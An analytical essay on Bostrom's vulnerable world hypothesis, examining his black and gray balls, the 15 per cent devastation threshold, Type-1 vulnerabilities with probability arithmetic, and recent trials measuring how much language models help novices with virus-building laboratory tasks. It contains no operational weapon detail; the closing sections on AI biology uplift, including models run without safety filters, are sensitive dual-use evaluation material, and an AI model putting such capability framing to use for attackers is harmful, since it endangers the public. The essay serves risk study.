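# Bostrom's types of civilizational vulnerability, gray-ball technologies and harm that comes in degrees

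## The urn of inventions and the objection that harm comes in degrees

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) holds, roughly, that at some level of technology civilization almost certainly comes to ruin, unless the world has by then acquired far stronger policing and global governance than it has ever had. Bertrand Russell raised this worry in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when he asked whether a scientific society could go on existing or must destroy itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it as a proposition with defined terms in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which appeared as a working paper in 2018 and as an article in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019.

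Bostrom pictures human creativity as a hand reaching into a giant urn. The balls are possible ideas, discoveries and inventions, and their colors stand for their effects. White balls are beneficial. Gray balls, which come in various shades, are moderately harmful or bring both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. FBK Magazine, published by an Italian research institute, gives oral rehydration solution as an example of a white ball because it has saved millions of people from dying of diarrheal disease. Its example of a gray ball is nuclear fission, which led to both a source of clean energy and the bombs that destroyed two Japanese cities. Bostrom also counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technologies.

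Bostrom thinks most of the balls drawn so far have been white. The human population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and income per head and life expectancy have also risen in the last two centuries. No ball drawn so far has been black for humanity as a whole. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than to care or wisdom in technology policy.

The luck matters because nobody can put a ball back. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent", Bostrom writes, and he illustrates this with an altered history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Suppose instead that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop their research without explaining why,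 and explaining would have spread the secret. Physicists in other countries would have found it whatever he did. Even if the resulting wars had set humanity back to a time before electricity, people would have rediscovered the method once they took up physics again. Fission was a gray ball because the bomb needs materials that are hard to make, which Szilard did not know when he had the idea.

### What the hypothesis states

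The VWH is the claim that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...". Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, so it can fall well short of extinction.

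Bostrom calls the way the world is now arranged the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. One is that states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Murder, for example, still happens although nearly every state tries to prevent it.

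States have a similarly limited capacity for global governance. They have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, especially where vital national security interests are involved. Governments do sometimes succeed, and Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He contrasts it with nuclear disarmament, where decades of effort produced only modest cuts although both superpowers accepted that the danger was real.

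The remaining feature is diversity of motives. The world contains a great many people and states, with a recognizably human range of aims. Many act largely from self-interest, seeking money, power, status or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves.

The argument that such people exist is statistical. Human character and circumstances vary so much, Bostrom reasons, that some fraction of people would choose any given action, however immoral or self-defeating. Their reasons might be ideological hatred, revenge, an extortion plot, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen. Threats do not work on them, so harsher penalties and better detection after the fact would not stop them. Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this undeterrable group, which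 would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. He offers no measurement behind the figure, and it is best read as an assumed order of magnitude. The size of the group also depends on the act, and Bostrom notes that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to hack a city's computers.

None of this implies that civilization is doomed, because the hypothesis concerns what happens by default. Bostrom uses "stabilization" to mean leaving the default condition far enough to keep a vulnerability from becoming a catastrophe. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 version of the argument for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, takes the same position. Bostrom says his main contribution is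 a set of useful concepts that help people notice considerations they would otherwise miss. Those considerations need further analysis before they can settle any policy.

This modesty leaves the article's main claim open to the objection that its concepts sort technologies badly, though merely doubting that the urn contains a black ball does not challenge that claim.

### The objection from degrees

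The natural objection to the urn is that harm comes in degrees. Technologies differ in how much harm they do, how likely they are to do it, and whom they hurt, and dividing them into black and not-black misdescribes these differences.

The careless version of the objection, that there can be no black balls because harm varies continuously, fails because a continuum with borderline cases can also contain clear ones. Some temperatures are clearly lethal, for example, even though temperature varies continuously. The VWH is true if the urn contains even one clear case.

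The better version of the objection is that, even if black balls exist, dividing technologies into black and not black hides large differences within each group. A technology with a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody alive is not black, because 10 per cent is not "extremely likely" on any ordinary reading. A technology that is certain to kill one person in a hundred is not black either, because that toll falls far below the stipulated meaning of devastation. Yet the expected number of deaths from the first is ten times as large, and only the first puts the survival of the species at stake. Someone who learned only that both were "not black" would miss these differences. Likewise, "black" covers both a technology that barely qualifies as devastating and one that leaves no survivors.

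A technology can hurt some populations far more than others. Bostrom himself writes that the European inventions that made it possible to cross oceans and project force could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, though they were not one for the Europeans. One could say that a ball's color is always relative to a population, and when Bostrom says that humanity has drawn no black ball, he means humanity as a whole. That choice is consistent, but it means that a technology may be the end of the world for some people and still count as gray.

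Some critics go further and question whether a technology has a color of its own. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the urn as full of technologies "of varying degrees of danger and reward" and argues that a ball's color depends on the balls drawn before it. It builds on Bostrom's concession that a period of vulnerability can end when protective technology arrives. If the protection had arrived first, the period would never have begun, and the same invention would have been a lighter color. For instance, cheap and effective vaccines might remove most of the danger of an engineered pathogen.

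The essay uses this to defend fast and unrestricted progress, but that defense needs a much stronger assumption, that every dangerous technology has an antidote somewhere in the urn. Bostrom would not accept this, because he thinks there may be no possible technology that protects against nuclear weapons. Even without that assumption, a protective technology can change the color of another ball, but protection comes in degrees. A vaccine that reaches half the population makes a pathogen less deadly, though not as much as full coverage would, and it is hard to say how much protection is enough to change the ball's color.

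Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, reaches a similar view from a more sympathetic starting point. He writes that the destructive power of a technology is "not purely intrinsic" to it. Fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire-retardant materials, a fire service and building laws, and whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends a good deal on the immune systems of the people exposed to it. Nielsen also proposes a rough opposite to the VWH, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. He notes that the two hypotheses are ends of a continuum, although much of the debate about governing technology proceeds as if one had to choose between them.

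Nielsen's continuum runs between hypotheses about the world, while the objection from degrees concerns single technologies, so he is not stating that objection. But his wording shows how much a threshold of likelihood can hide. Suppose the worst ball in the urn has a 30 per cent chance of ending civilization. That outcome is far from inevitable, so a world with this urn satisfies the Friendly World Hypothesis as he phrases it, though few people would call it friendly. Nielsen admits that he is unsure of the best formulation, but the problem is probably not his choice of words, since any statement built on "nearly inevitable" or "extremely likely" will treat a 30 per cent chance and a negligible one alike.

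Bostrom acknowledges that the urn metaphor has limitations and proposes several changes. The balls could have textures that correlate with their colors, so that inventors get some warning before they pull one out. Strings could tie certain balls together, so that one discovery brings others with it. The urn should be long and tubular, because some technologies have to come before others, and a crowd of prospectors should be grabbing at once instead of a single careful hand. These changes bear on foresight, order and the number of inventors, but leave the colors as they were.

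Apart from these repairs, the article contains two resources that a defender could use, the typology and the gray balls. The typology sorts vulnerabilities by how devastation comes about: through a hidden risk that nobody intended (Type-0), through mass destruction becoming easy enough for the apocalyptic residual (Type-1), through incentives for powerful actors to use devastating capabilities (Type-2a), or through slight damage by many people that adds up (Type-2b). The gray balls represent technologies that are moderately harmful or mixed, so a technology that isn't a black ball need not be safe.

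### Three tests for the scheme

Whether these resources answer the objection that harm comes in degrees depends on what we expect them to do. Three tests separate the questions that the objection conflates. The tests don't consider who suffers, because Bostrom measures devastation by worldwide deaths and lost economic output, so a catastrophe for one people counts only for what it adds to those totals.

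One way to test whether the size of the harm matters in Bostrom's scheme is to compare two technologies that are equally easy to use and equally tempting, one of which would lead to ten million deaths and the other to a billion. Both death tolls fall short of 15 per cent of a world population of eight billion. The scheme passes only if the difference between them affects either the diagnosis of a type of vulnerability or the ball's shade of gray.

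A scheme can also be judged by whether it distinguishes between different likelihoods of the same damage. A 2 per cent chance of devastation and a 40 per cent chance are both less than "extremely likely", but most people would want to know which they faced. A scheme could grade incidents carefully by death toll and still treat all uncertain catastrophes alike, whatever their odds.

**Do those differences still count once the verdict is given?** This is the most demanding of the tests, because a classification can be based on fine distinctions that the final label leaves out. An examiner may carefully mark a paper out of a hundred but publish only "pass" or "fail", so nobody reading the list can tell a 51 from a 95. Similarly, someone might consider both the size and the likelihood of harm when judging a technology black or gray, but report only the color. The countermeasures Bostrom discusses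 range from background checks in certain laboratories to continuous surveillance of everyone on Earth. Once a ball has been called gray, a person choosing among them still needs to know how bad it is and how probable its worst effects are.

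## Setting the line for civilizational devastation

Whether a technology is a black ball depends on how much destruction counts as devastation. All four of Bostrom's types of vulnerability depend on this threshold, since each describes a different route to devastation. Bostrom's default threshold, the severity line, is the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall in world GDP (the value of everything the world produces in a year) of more than half for over a decade. Meeting either criterion is enough, so a plague that killed a fifth of humanity would count even if the economy recovered quickly, and so would an economic collapse of the required depth and length in which few people died.

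### How much destruction the line requires

UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking* (2024) gives a world population of nearly 8.2 billion in mid-2024, which puts the 15 per cent line at about 1.23 billion deaths. The UN projection for July 2026, reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), is 8.30 billion, which raises the line to about 1.245 billion. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for the same month, so the choice of agency alone shifts the line by about 15 million deaths.

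Because the criterion is a percentage, the number of deaths it requires grows with the population. According to the United Nations' *Our growing population*, the world will have 9 billion people by 2037 and about 10.3 billion at its peak in the mid-2080s. The line would be 1.35 billion deaths in 2037 and about 1.55 billion at the peak. A catastrophe that killed 1.3 billion people would count as devastation today, at 15.7 per cent of the population, but not in 2037, at 14.4 per cent. Bostrom's criterion measures damage relative to the size of civilization, which is a reasonable choice for a hypothesis about civilization, though not the only possible one.

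The line is high by historical standards. Bostrom notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity that the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War killed together, which implies a combined share below 7.5 per cent. The comparison depends on a fairly low figure for the flu, which historians estimate killed about 3 to 6 per cent of the world population. A toll of 6 per cent would leave only 1.5 points for the two world wars, which is too little. Still, the usual estimates put the combined toll of all three events well below 15 per cent. Even the Black Death, which may have killed a tenth of the people then alive, would have fallen short of the line on deaths alone.

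The economic criterion is further from historical experience. Bostrom writes that a 50 per cent fall in world GDP would be larger than any in recorded history. He puts the loss of world output in the Great Depression at no more than about 15 per cent. The world economy made up most of that loss within a few years, although some models suggest the slump did lasting harm to trade. A second Great Depression would therefore be too shallow and too brief to meet the criterion. Bostrom describes even the attacks of 11 September 2001 as "insignificantly small-scale" by the standards of his article.

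The line is far below extinction, though. If 15 per cent of today's population died, about 7 billion people would survive, roughly as many as were alive around 2010.

### Why the line lies below extinction

Bostrom sets the bar there because he wants to know whether the consequences of staying in the semi-anarchic default condition are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes needed to leave it. People have good reasons to fear mass surveillance and world government, but few would refuse them until the only alternative was human extinction. Bostrom suggests that even someone highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably favor a large increase in it if nothing else could prevent occasional region-wide destruction. He adds that someone who values living in a sovereign state might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

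This reasoning explains why the line should be lower than extinction, but not why it should be 15 per cent. The surveillance example suggests a lower figure. A technology that occasionally destroyed a region of 400 million people would kill less than 5 per cent of humanity each time, yet Bostrom expects such destruction to win over people who distrust surveillance. Someone who thought a world government would probably become a permanent tyranny might set the line for accepting one far above 15 per cent. The amount of harm that justifies a remedy depends on how bad the remedy is, so a single figure can only be a rough compromise, and Bostrom says he is stipulating his.

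Bostrom also describes a stricter alternative, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis (x-VWH), which holds that at some level of technology an existential catastrophe happens by default. An existential catastrophe is either the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanent damage to its potential for creating value.

Moving from one line to the other can change the class of a technology, even if the technology and the people who want to use it stay the same. Suppose somebody discovers an easy way to make a pathogen that would kill 20 per cent of the world population, about 1.66 billion people, before immunity among the survivors ended the pandemic. Under present conditions somebody is extremely likely to release it, and the world economy would recover within ten years. This technology is a black ball under Bostrom's stipulated line, but only a very dark gray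 one under the x-VWH, because humanity would rebuild and keep its long-term prospects. It would also be gray if the line were set at 25 per cent.

Bostrom's story of easily made nuclear weapons is harder to place under the x-VWH. The bombing would leave survivors, but they would remember or rediscover how to make the bombs. If every recovery ended in another round of destruction, humanity might never again get far beyond a society without electricity, which could count as permanent damage to its potential. Applying the existential line requires forecasting the centuries after the catastrophe, whereas the death criterion requires only an estimate of the death toll.

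The x-VWH therefore uses a different criterion, rather than just raising the 15 per cent threshold to 100. Bostrom says that a complete halt to invention would amount to an existential catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. Such a halt could occur without any deaths or fall in output, so it could be an existential catastrophe without meeting either of the numerical criteria for civilizational devastation.

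Where the line is set also affects comparisons between kinds of risk. Bostrom thinks technology plausibly endangers civilization more than nature does, but concedes that this is less clear at his chosen line than for existential catastrophe. He doesn't say why, but the likely reason is that natural disasters able to kill a billion people are less rare than those able to kill everyone.

Where the line is set also affects which precautions look worthwhile. A reader in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* wonders about a system of bunkers from which survivors could rebuild society, and observes that it would be relevant only to a catastrophe close to extinction. If 7 billion people were still alive, they wouldn't need bunkers to restart civilization.

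### Cases near the line

Based on the UN's population figure for July 2026, a catastrophe that killed 14 per cent of humanity would kill 1.16 billion people. One that killed 16 per cent would kill 1.33 billion, about 166 million more, and only this larger catastrophe would meet the death criterion.

In practice, nobody could be sure which side of the line an event of this size fell on. Historians still disagree by a factor of two about the death toll of the 1918 flu, so they could hardly tell 14 per cent from 16 after a catastrophe that had destroyed many of the records.

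A different problem arises when an event combines deaths with economic loss. Suppose 10 per cent of the world population dies and world GDP falls by 40 per cent for fifteen years. This event meets neither criterion, although it causes two thirds of the deaths needed to meet one and four fifths of the economic loss needed to meet the other. Many people would think it worse than a catastrophe that killed 15 per cent and left the survivors as well off as before, which would qualify.

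Bostrom's definition covers any event "at least as bad as" one of the two losses, and that phrase offers a way to include the mixed case. If the two criteria are benchmarks of badness, an event can qualify by being equally bad in some other way. The classifier then needs a rate of exchange between deaths and lost output, which Bostrom does not provide. A crude method would be to express each loss as a fraction of its benchmark and add the fractions:

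10/15 + 40/50 = 0.67 + 0.80 = 1.47

A total of 1 or more would count as devastation, so the mixed case qualifies. The sum counts some of the damage twice, because a world with 10 per cent fewer people would produce less anyway. If we attribute 10 of the 40 points of lost GDP to the deaths and subtract them, the total is still about 1.27. The method also assumes that halving world output for a decade is as bad as 1.2 billion deaths, and that harms simply add up. Someone who cares much more about lives than about income could reject both assumptions.

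The same phrase also changes the case of 14 per cent. A real catastrophe that killed 1.16 billion people would also injure many others, ruin cities and disrupt trade. Altogether, it would probably be at least as bad as the deaths of 15 per cent of the population with no other harm, so it would count as devastation. The doubtful cases would then be lower, perhaps at 11 or 12 per cent. This reading makes the definition more sensible, but anyone applying it has to judge how bad an event is overall instead of relying on a count of the dead.

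The duration of harm also makes the line hard to set. A 60 per cent fall in GDP that lasted eight years would not meet the economic criterion, while a 51 per cent fall that lasted eleven years would. Bostrom sets no period for deaths. A technology that caused 25 million extra deaths a year would kill 1.25 billion people in fifty years, and anyone classifying it would have to decide whether those deaths make up one destructive event. Bostrom does let separate harms add up, since he imagines in a note that several regimes might jointly reach the threshold by killing their own citizens, but he doesn't say how far apart in time those harms could be.

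The economic criterion also needs a baseline. Bostrom's comparison with the Great Depression suggests that he measures the fall from output before the event. An economist might prefer to measure it from the level that output would otherwise have reached. If the economy would have grown by 3 per cent a year, output after a decade would have been about a third higher than at the start. An economy at half that level would be only a third smaller than before the event, so it would meet the criterion only on the economist's baseline.

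### Whether an arbitrary line is a defect

Bostrom gives no argument for setting the line at 15 per cent rather than 12 or 20. The objection that harm comes in degrees does not depend on this omission, because any line on a continuous scale separates cases that are nearly alike. A driver doing 51 kilometers an hour is hardly more dangerous than one doing 49, yet a town with a limit of 50 makes no mistake when it fines only the faster driver. The town needs a rule that drivers can know in advance and the police can enforce, though a limit of 45 or 55 might have served just as well. A poverty line likewise separates families whose incomes differ by a few coins. Neither line has a single correct position, so looking harder for one would not help.

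The important question is how people use such lines. Where fines rise with speed, a driver just over the limit pays a little, and one who doubles it may lose their license. Economists who count the people below a poverty line often also report the poverty gap, which measures how far below the line those people are. In both cases, the line determines who is included, and a separate measure records how far past it they are. A welfare office that paid a full benefit to every family below the poverty line and nothing to those above it would treat almost identical families very differently, and moving the line would only change which families those were.

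The severity line describes reasonably well the kind of event Bostrom has in mind, one much worse than the world wars but possibly far short of extinction. It would be a poor strict cutoff for policy, because a technology that threatened 16 per cent of humanity would justify worldwide surveillance while one that threatened 14 per cent would justify nothing.

A person classifying a technology can test how much the verdict depends on the exact threshold by varying it. With the 2026 population, thresholds of 10, 15 and 20 per cent correspond to 830 million, 1.245 billion and 1.66 billion deaths. One of Bostrom's scenarios involves a biological agent that could kill billions of people after a single release. Even two billion deaths would count as devastation at all three thresholds, so the verdict doesn't depend on choosing 15 per cent. A technology that would kill one billion people crosses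 only the lowest threshold. In such a case, the person classifying it should report the expected death toll along with the verdict, because another careful person could accept every estimate and still call the ball gray.

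## Type-1 vulnerabilities and the trade between ease and destructiveness

A technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability when it is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely. A few members of that group are enough to cause the devastation if they can get the means.

Under Bostrom's definition, the more destructive a single incident is, the less easy it has to be to cause for the technology to qualify. A technology that does moderate harm qualifies only if the harm is extremely easy to cause, but extreme harm need only be moderately easy. The definition sets no separate minimum for ease or destructiveness. Degrees of harm therefore matter to the diagnosis, since both quantities vary continuously and a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

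### Bostrom's nuclear and biological cases

In "easy nukes", the story of Szilard's battery, metal and glass, one person can make a bomb that destroys a metropolis. That person still could not devastate civilization, because building hundreds of bombs and carrying them to hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very hard even if each bomb were easy to make. Bostrom counts the case as a Type-1 vulnerability because he thinks hundreds of separate people would each destroy at least one city. He adds in a note that they would not have to coordinate. This matters because the police can infiltrate a conspiracy of several hundred people but not several hundred strangers.

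Bostrom says that a "very easy nukes" scenario, in which anybody can put together a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, would definitely qualify as a type-1 vulnerability.

In the borderline case, "moderately easy nukes", a team of five semi-skilled people has to work for a year to produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons, well below that of the Hiroshima bomb. Bostrom says this "might not quite rise" to the level of a civilizational vulnerability. Most cities would probably escape destruction, although a well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous.

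A rough calculation supports his hesitation. Suppose each device kills 50,000 people. Reaching the severity line of about 1.23 billion deaths would then take 24,600 devices, or 123,000 person-years of work. If the apocalyptic residual were one person in a million, its 8,200 members could form 1,640 teams of five. Every team would have to build bombs full time for fifteen years without the police catching anyone.

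In Bostrom's next scenario, "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people again work for a year, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. One successful team is enough, and Bostrom expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. He points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them. This shows that organized groups have wanted weapons of mass destruction, but it is weaker evidence that they would have released something likely to kill their own followers too.

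Varying the deaths per incident while keeping the severity line at 1.23 billion deaths makes the trade easier to see. The last column expresses ease as the share of 8,200 willing people who would each have to succeed once to reach that line.

| Deaths from one incident | Incidents needed | Share of willing people who must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 24,600 | 300% (three incidents each) |
| 3 million | 410 | 5% |
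| 30 million | 41 | 0.5% |
| 300 million | 5 | 0.06% |
| 1.23 billion or more | 1 | 0.01% |

A weapon that kills 30 million people at a time can be ten times harder to use than one that kills 3 million and still do the same total damage. In the table, the number of willing people is fixed, but it probably varies, since presumably fewer people would be willing to end billions of lives than to destroy one city. Greater destructiveness then reduces both the number of attackers needed and the number available. The inverse relationship holds only if the first effect is stronger. That seems likely in the bio-doom case, where the number needed falls to one, but it is an assumption about human motives, which nobody has measured.

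### When a fifth more attacks reverses the verdict

The table gives the number of attacks that would cross the severity line, but a Type-1 diagnosis also requires that this many attacks be extremely likely to occur. Bostrom puts no figure on "extremely likely", so we will use 95 per cent as an example and call this cut-off the probability line.

If attackers with the weapon that kills 3 million people each time act independently, the number of attacks follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events that happen at a known average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of the average, so large counts tend to stay within a small percentage of their average. If we expect 370 attacks, the standard deviation is about 19, so 410 attacks would be about two standard deviations above the average, and the chance of reaching 410 is about 2 per cent. If we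 expect 450 attacks, the chance of reaching 410 is about 97 per cent.

Expected deaths are 1.11 billion in one case and 1.35 billion in the other, a difference of just over a fifth. Yet devastation is very unlikely in the first case and extremely likely in the second, so the first technology is gray and the second is black. The chance of devastation rises from 5 to 95 per cent as the expected number of attacks increases from roughly 380 to 445. This is a very good illustration of the objection that harm comes in degrees, because a modest increase in harm changes the verdict from gray to black.

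But the step is this steep only because the example assumes that we know the attack rate, which nobody would. Suppose the best estimate is 370 attacks, and we are 90 per cent sure the true rate lies between a third and three times that figure. Under a lognormal distribution, which treats errors by the same factor in either direction as equally likely, the chance of devastation is then about 44 per cent. With a best estimate of 450 and the same uncertainty, it is about 56 per cent. Going from 370 to 450 therefore raises the probability by about twelve points, rather than from near zero to near certainty as it did when the rate was known.

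The step is also less steep if attacks depend on one another. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack of this kind the idea would be familiar everywhere, which suggests that others would copy it. If attacks came in independent batches of ten, 410 attacks would be 41 batches, and chance would have a larger effect on the outcome.

| What we assume about the attacks | Chance of devastation, best estimate 370 | Chance of devastation, best estimate 450 |
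|---|---|---|
| Independent, at a known rate | 2% | 97% |
| In independent batches of ten, at a known rate | 28% | 74% |
| Independent, rate uncertain by a factor of 3 | 44% | 56% |
| Independent, rate uncertain by a factor of 10 | 47% | 53% |

Uncertainty makes the scale smoother, but it also makes a Type-1 diagnosis much harder to reach. If the best estimate could be off by a factor of three either way, it has to rise to about 1,230 attacks before devastation is 95 per cent likely. An analyst who admits to knowing little about the attack rate will therefore rarely call anything a Type-1 vulnerability, even when the chance of devastation is close to 50 per cent. The verdict "not Type-1" may reflect the analyst's ignorance more than the safety of the technology.

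For weapons that need only one success, as in the bio-doom case, the probability rises gradually even when we know the rate. The chance of at least one success is 5 per cent when we expect 0.05 successes, 63 per cent when we expect one, and 95 per cent when we expect three. Expected successes have to grow almost sixtyfold to take the chance from 5 to 95 per cent, whereas for the bombs they have to grow by less than a fifth. The chance can also get high without any single group being likely to succeed. If a thousand groups each had a 0.3 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 95 per cent.

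This calculation requires a period of time, which the definition of Type-1 does not specify. If a successful release had a 1 per cent chance each year, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over 300 years. Whether such a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how long the world would have to wait for a vaccine or other protection against it.

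The figure of 410 attacks is also uncertain because people would respond to the early bombs. Bostrom expects that they would flee the cities and that governments might ban glass and confiscate batteries. Later bombs would then kill fewer people each, so the death toll would grow more slowly than the number of attacks. But a world that had given up its cities and electricity would probably lose more than half its output for over a decade, and so meet the economic criterion well before the 410th bomb.

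### Why halving the apocalyptic residual helps so little

Bostrom argues that having fewer people who want to destroy things would reduce Type-1 risk surprisingly little. He thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would more plausibly cut the expected risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by 5 or 10 per cent than by anywhere near half.

His reason is that we don't know how destructive a future black ball will be, so we can't tell how many willing people it would take to devastate civilization with it. He suggests spreading our expectations for that number fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude (a log-uniform distribution), so that it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

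Bostrom does not show a calculation, but a simple one gives figures like his. It is a reconstruction, and he may have arrived at them another way. Let R be the number of willing people who exist and K the number needed for devastation. Assume that K is log-uniform from 1 up to some maximum M that is larger than R, and that devastation follows whenever K is no greater than R. Then:

Risk before halving = log R / log M

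Risk after halving = (log R − log 2) / log M

Relative reduction = log 2 / log R

The maximum M drops out, so we don't have to guess it. For R = 8,200, or one person in a million, the reduction is 0.693/9.012, or about 7.7 per cent, near the middle of Bostrom's range. The formula gives 10 per cent when R is about 1,000 and 5 per cent when it is about a million, so his range covers any residual between roughly one person in 8 million and one in 8,000.

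Counting halvings gives the same result without logarithms. Going from 8,200 people to one takes thirteen halvings, and under the log-uniform assumption each removes a thirteenth of the original risk. The first halving helps only against technologies that need between 4,100 and 8,200 willing people, not against those that need one or a hundred. Halving the risk would require the residual to shrink from 8,200 to about 90, a reduction of nearly 99 per cent.

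The small percentage is an average over unknown technologies, and it can badly mislead when we know something about the technology in question. In the example of the bombs that kill 3 million people each, with 450 expected attacks, halving the number of attackers would cut the expected number of attacks to 225 and the chance of devastation from 97 per cent to practically zero. If we had expected 2,000 attacks, halving them would have almost no effect on that chance. For a pathogen with three expected releases, each enough to devastate civilization, halving the number of attackers would lower the chance from 95 to 78 per cent. Bostrom's claim is therefore relevant to deciding whether to invest in changing people's motives before anyone knows which technologies will be discovered. Once a particular technology has arrived, we should use the numbers for that technology instead of the general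 estimate.

Bostrom allows that a dangerous technique might at first be usable only by people with special training in one type of laboratory, and might take several years to become easy enough for everybody else. During those years, screening applicants to such laboratories more closely could reduce the risk noticeably, because few people would need to be screened.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom pays little attention to who belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy everything. He argues that its membership is not fixed and that we should ask which experiences turn people into members, and his own answer is totalitarianism. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien civilization to invade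 the Earth. If repressive regimes and ideologies produce a significant fraction of the residual, then limiting the spread of totalitarianism would shrink it without re-engineering human nature.

A novel can illustrate this mechanism but cannot show how common it is. Even if Ćirković is right, under the reconstructed formula a program that prevented half of all radicalization would cut the risk from unknown technologies by only about 8 per cent. His argument is stronger as a warning that expanded surveillance, even by well-meaning governments, could radicalize more people and so enlarge the group it is meant to stop.

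### Measuring how easy it is

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has made a present-day version of the Type-1 argument. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he fears that there are many malicious but otherwise average people, and that one of them will eventually use AI to kill millions if it provides an easy way to do so. The article also reports the view of David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. In his view, most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the biological expertise and the resources. Both men think safety depends on few people being both willing and able to carry out such an attack. They leave open how fast that group is growing, though researchers have begun to measure the growth in ability.

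The largest experiment so far is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. The participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five laboratory tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The LLMs ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

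Four people in the LLM group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference is far too small to draw any conclusion from. Pooling the results for all five tasks, the researchers estimated that LLM access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a substantial help. The LLM group did get further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

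The trial had less statistical power than its designers had planned, because so few people finished. They had assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that LLMs made no difference, though it is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for these novices using these models.

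For a Type-1 diagnosis, the proportion of people who succeed matters as well as the difference between the groups. Nine of the 153 participants, about 6 per cent, completed the core sequence. At that rate, about 480 of 8,200 people would finish, and in the bio-doom case a single success is enough. This is not an estimate of how many people could make a weapon, because Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anybody to join the separate tasks into one project. The arithmetic shows only that a low average success rate is little reassurance when one or two exceptional people could do the damage.

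Tests done on a computer gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the assisted novices beat the experts, who had also used the internet. The LLMs alone often scored higher than the assisted novices, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, published one trial author's reflections on this difference. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work.

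One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to learn from a text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that wrong advice also played a part. In one task, 56 people in the LLM group appeared to have planned the work correctly, but only 12 succeeded, which pointed to a lack of manual skill. But the participants' notebooks showed that at most 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical step could be as high as 41 per cent, instead of 21. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

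This matters for anyone using the trial to judge whether a technology is easy. Manual skill may stay scarce for a long time, but errors in advice can disappear with the next model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A better laboratory result with 2026 models would not be surprising, though nobody seems to have published one yet.

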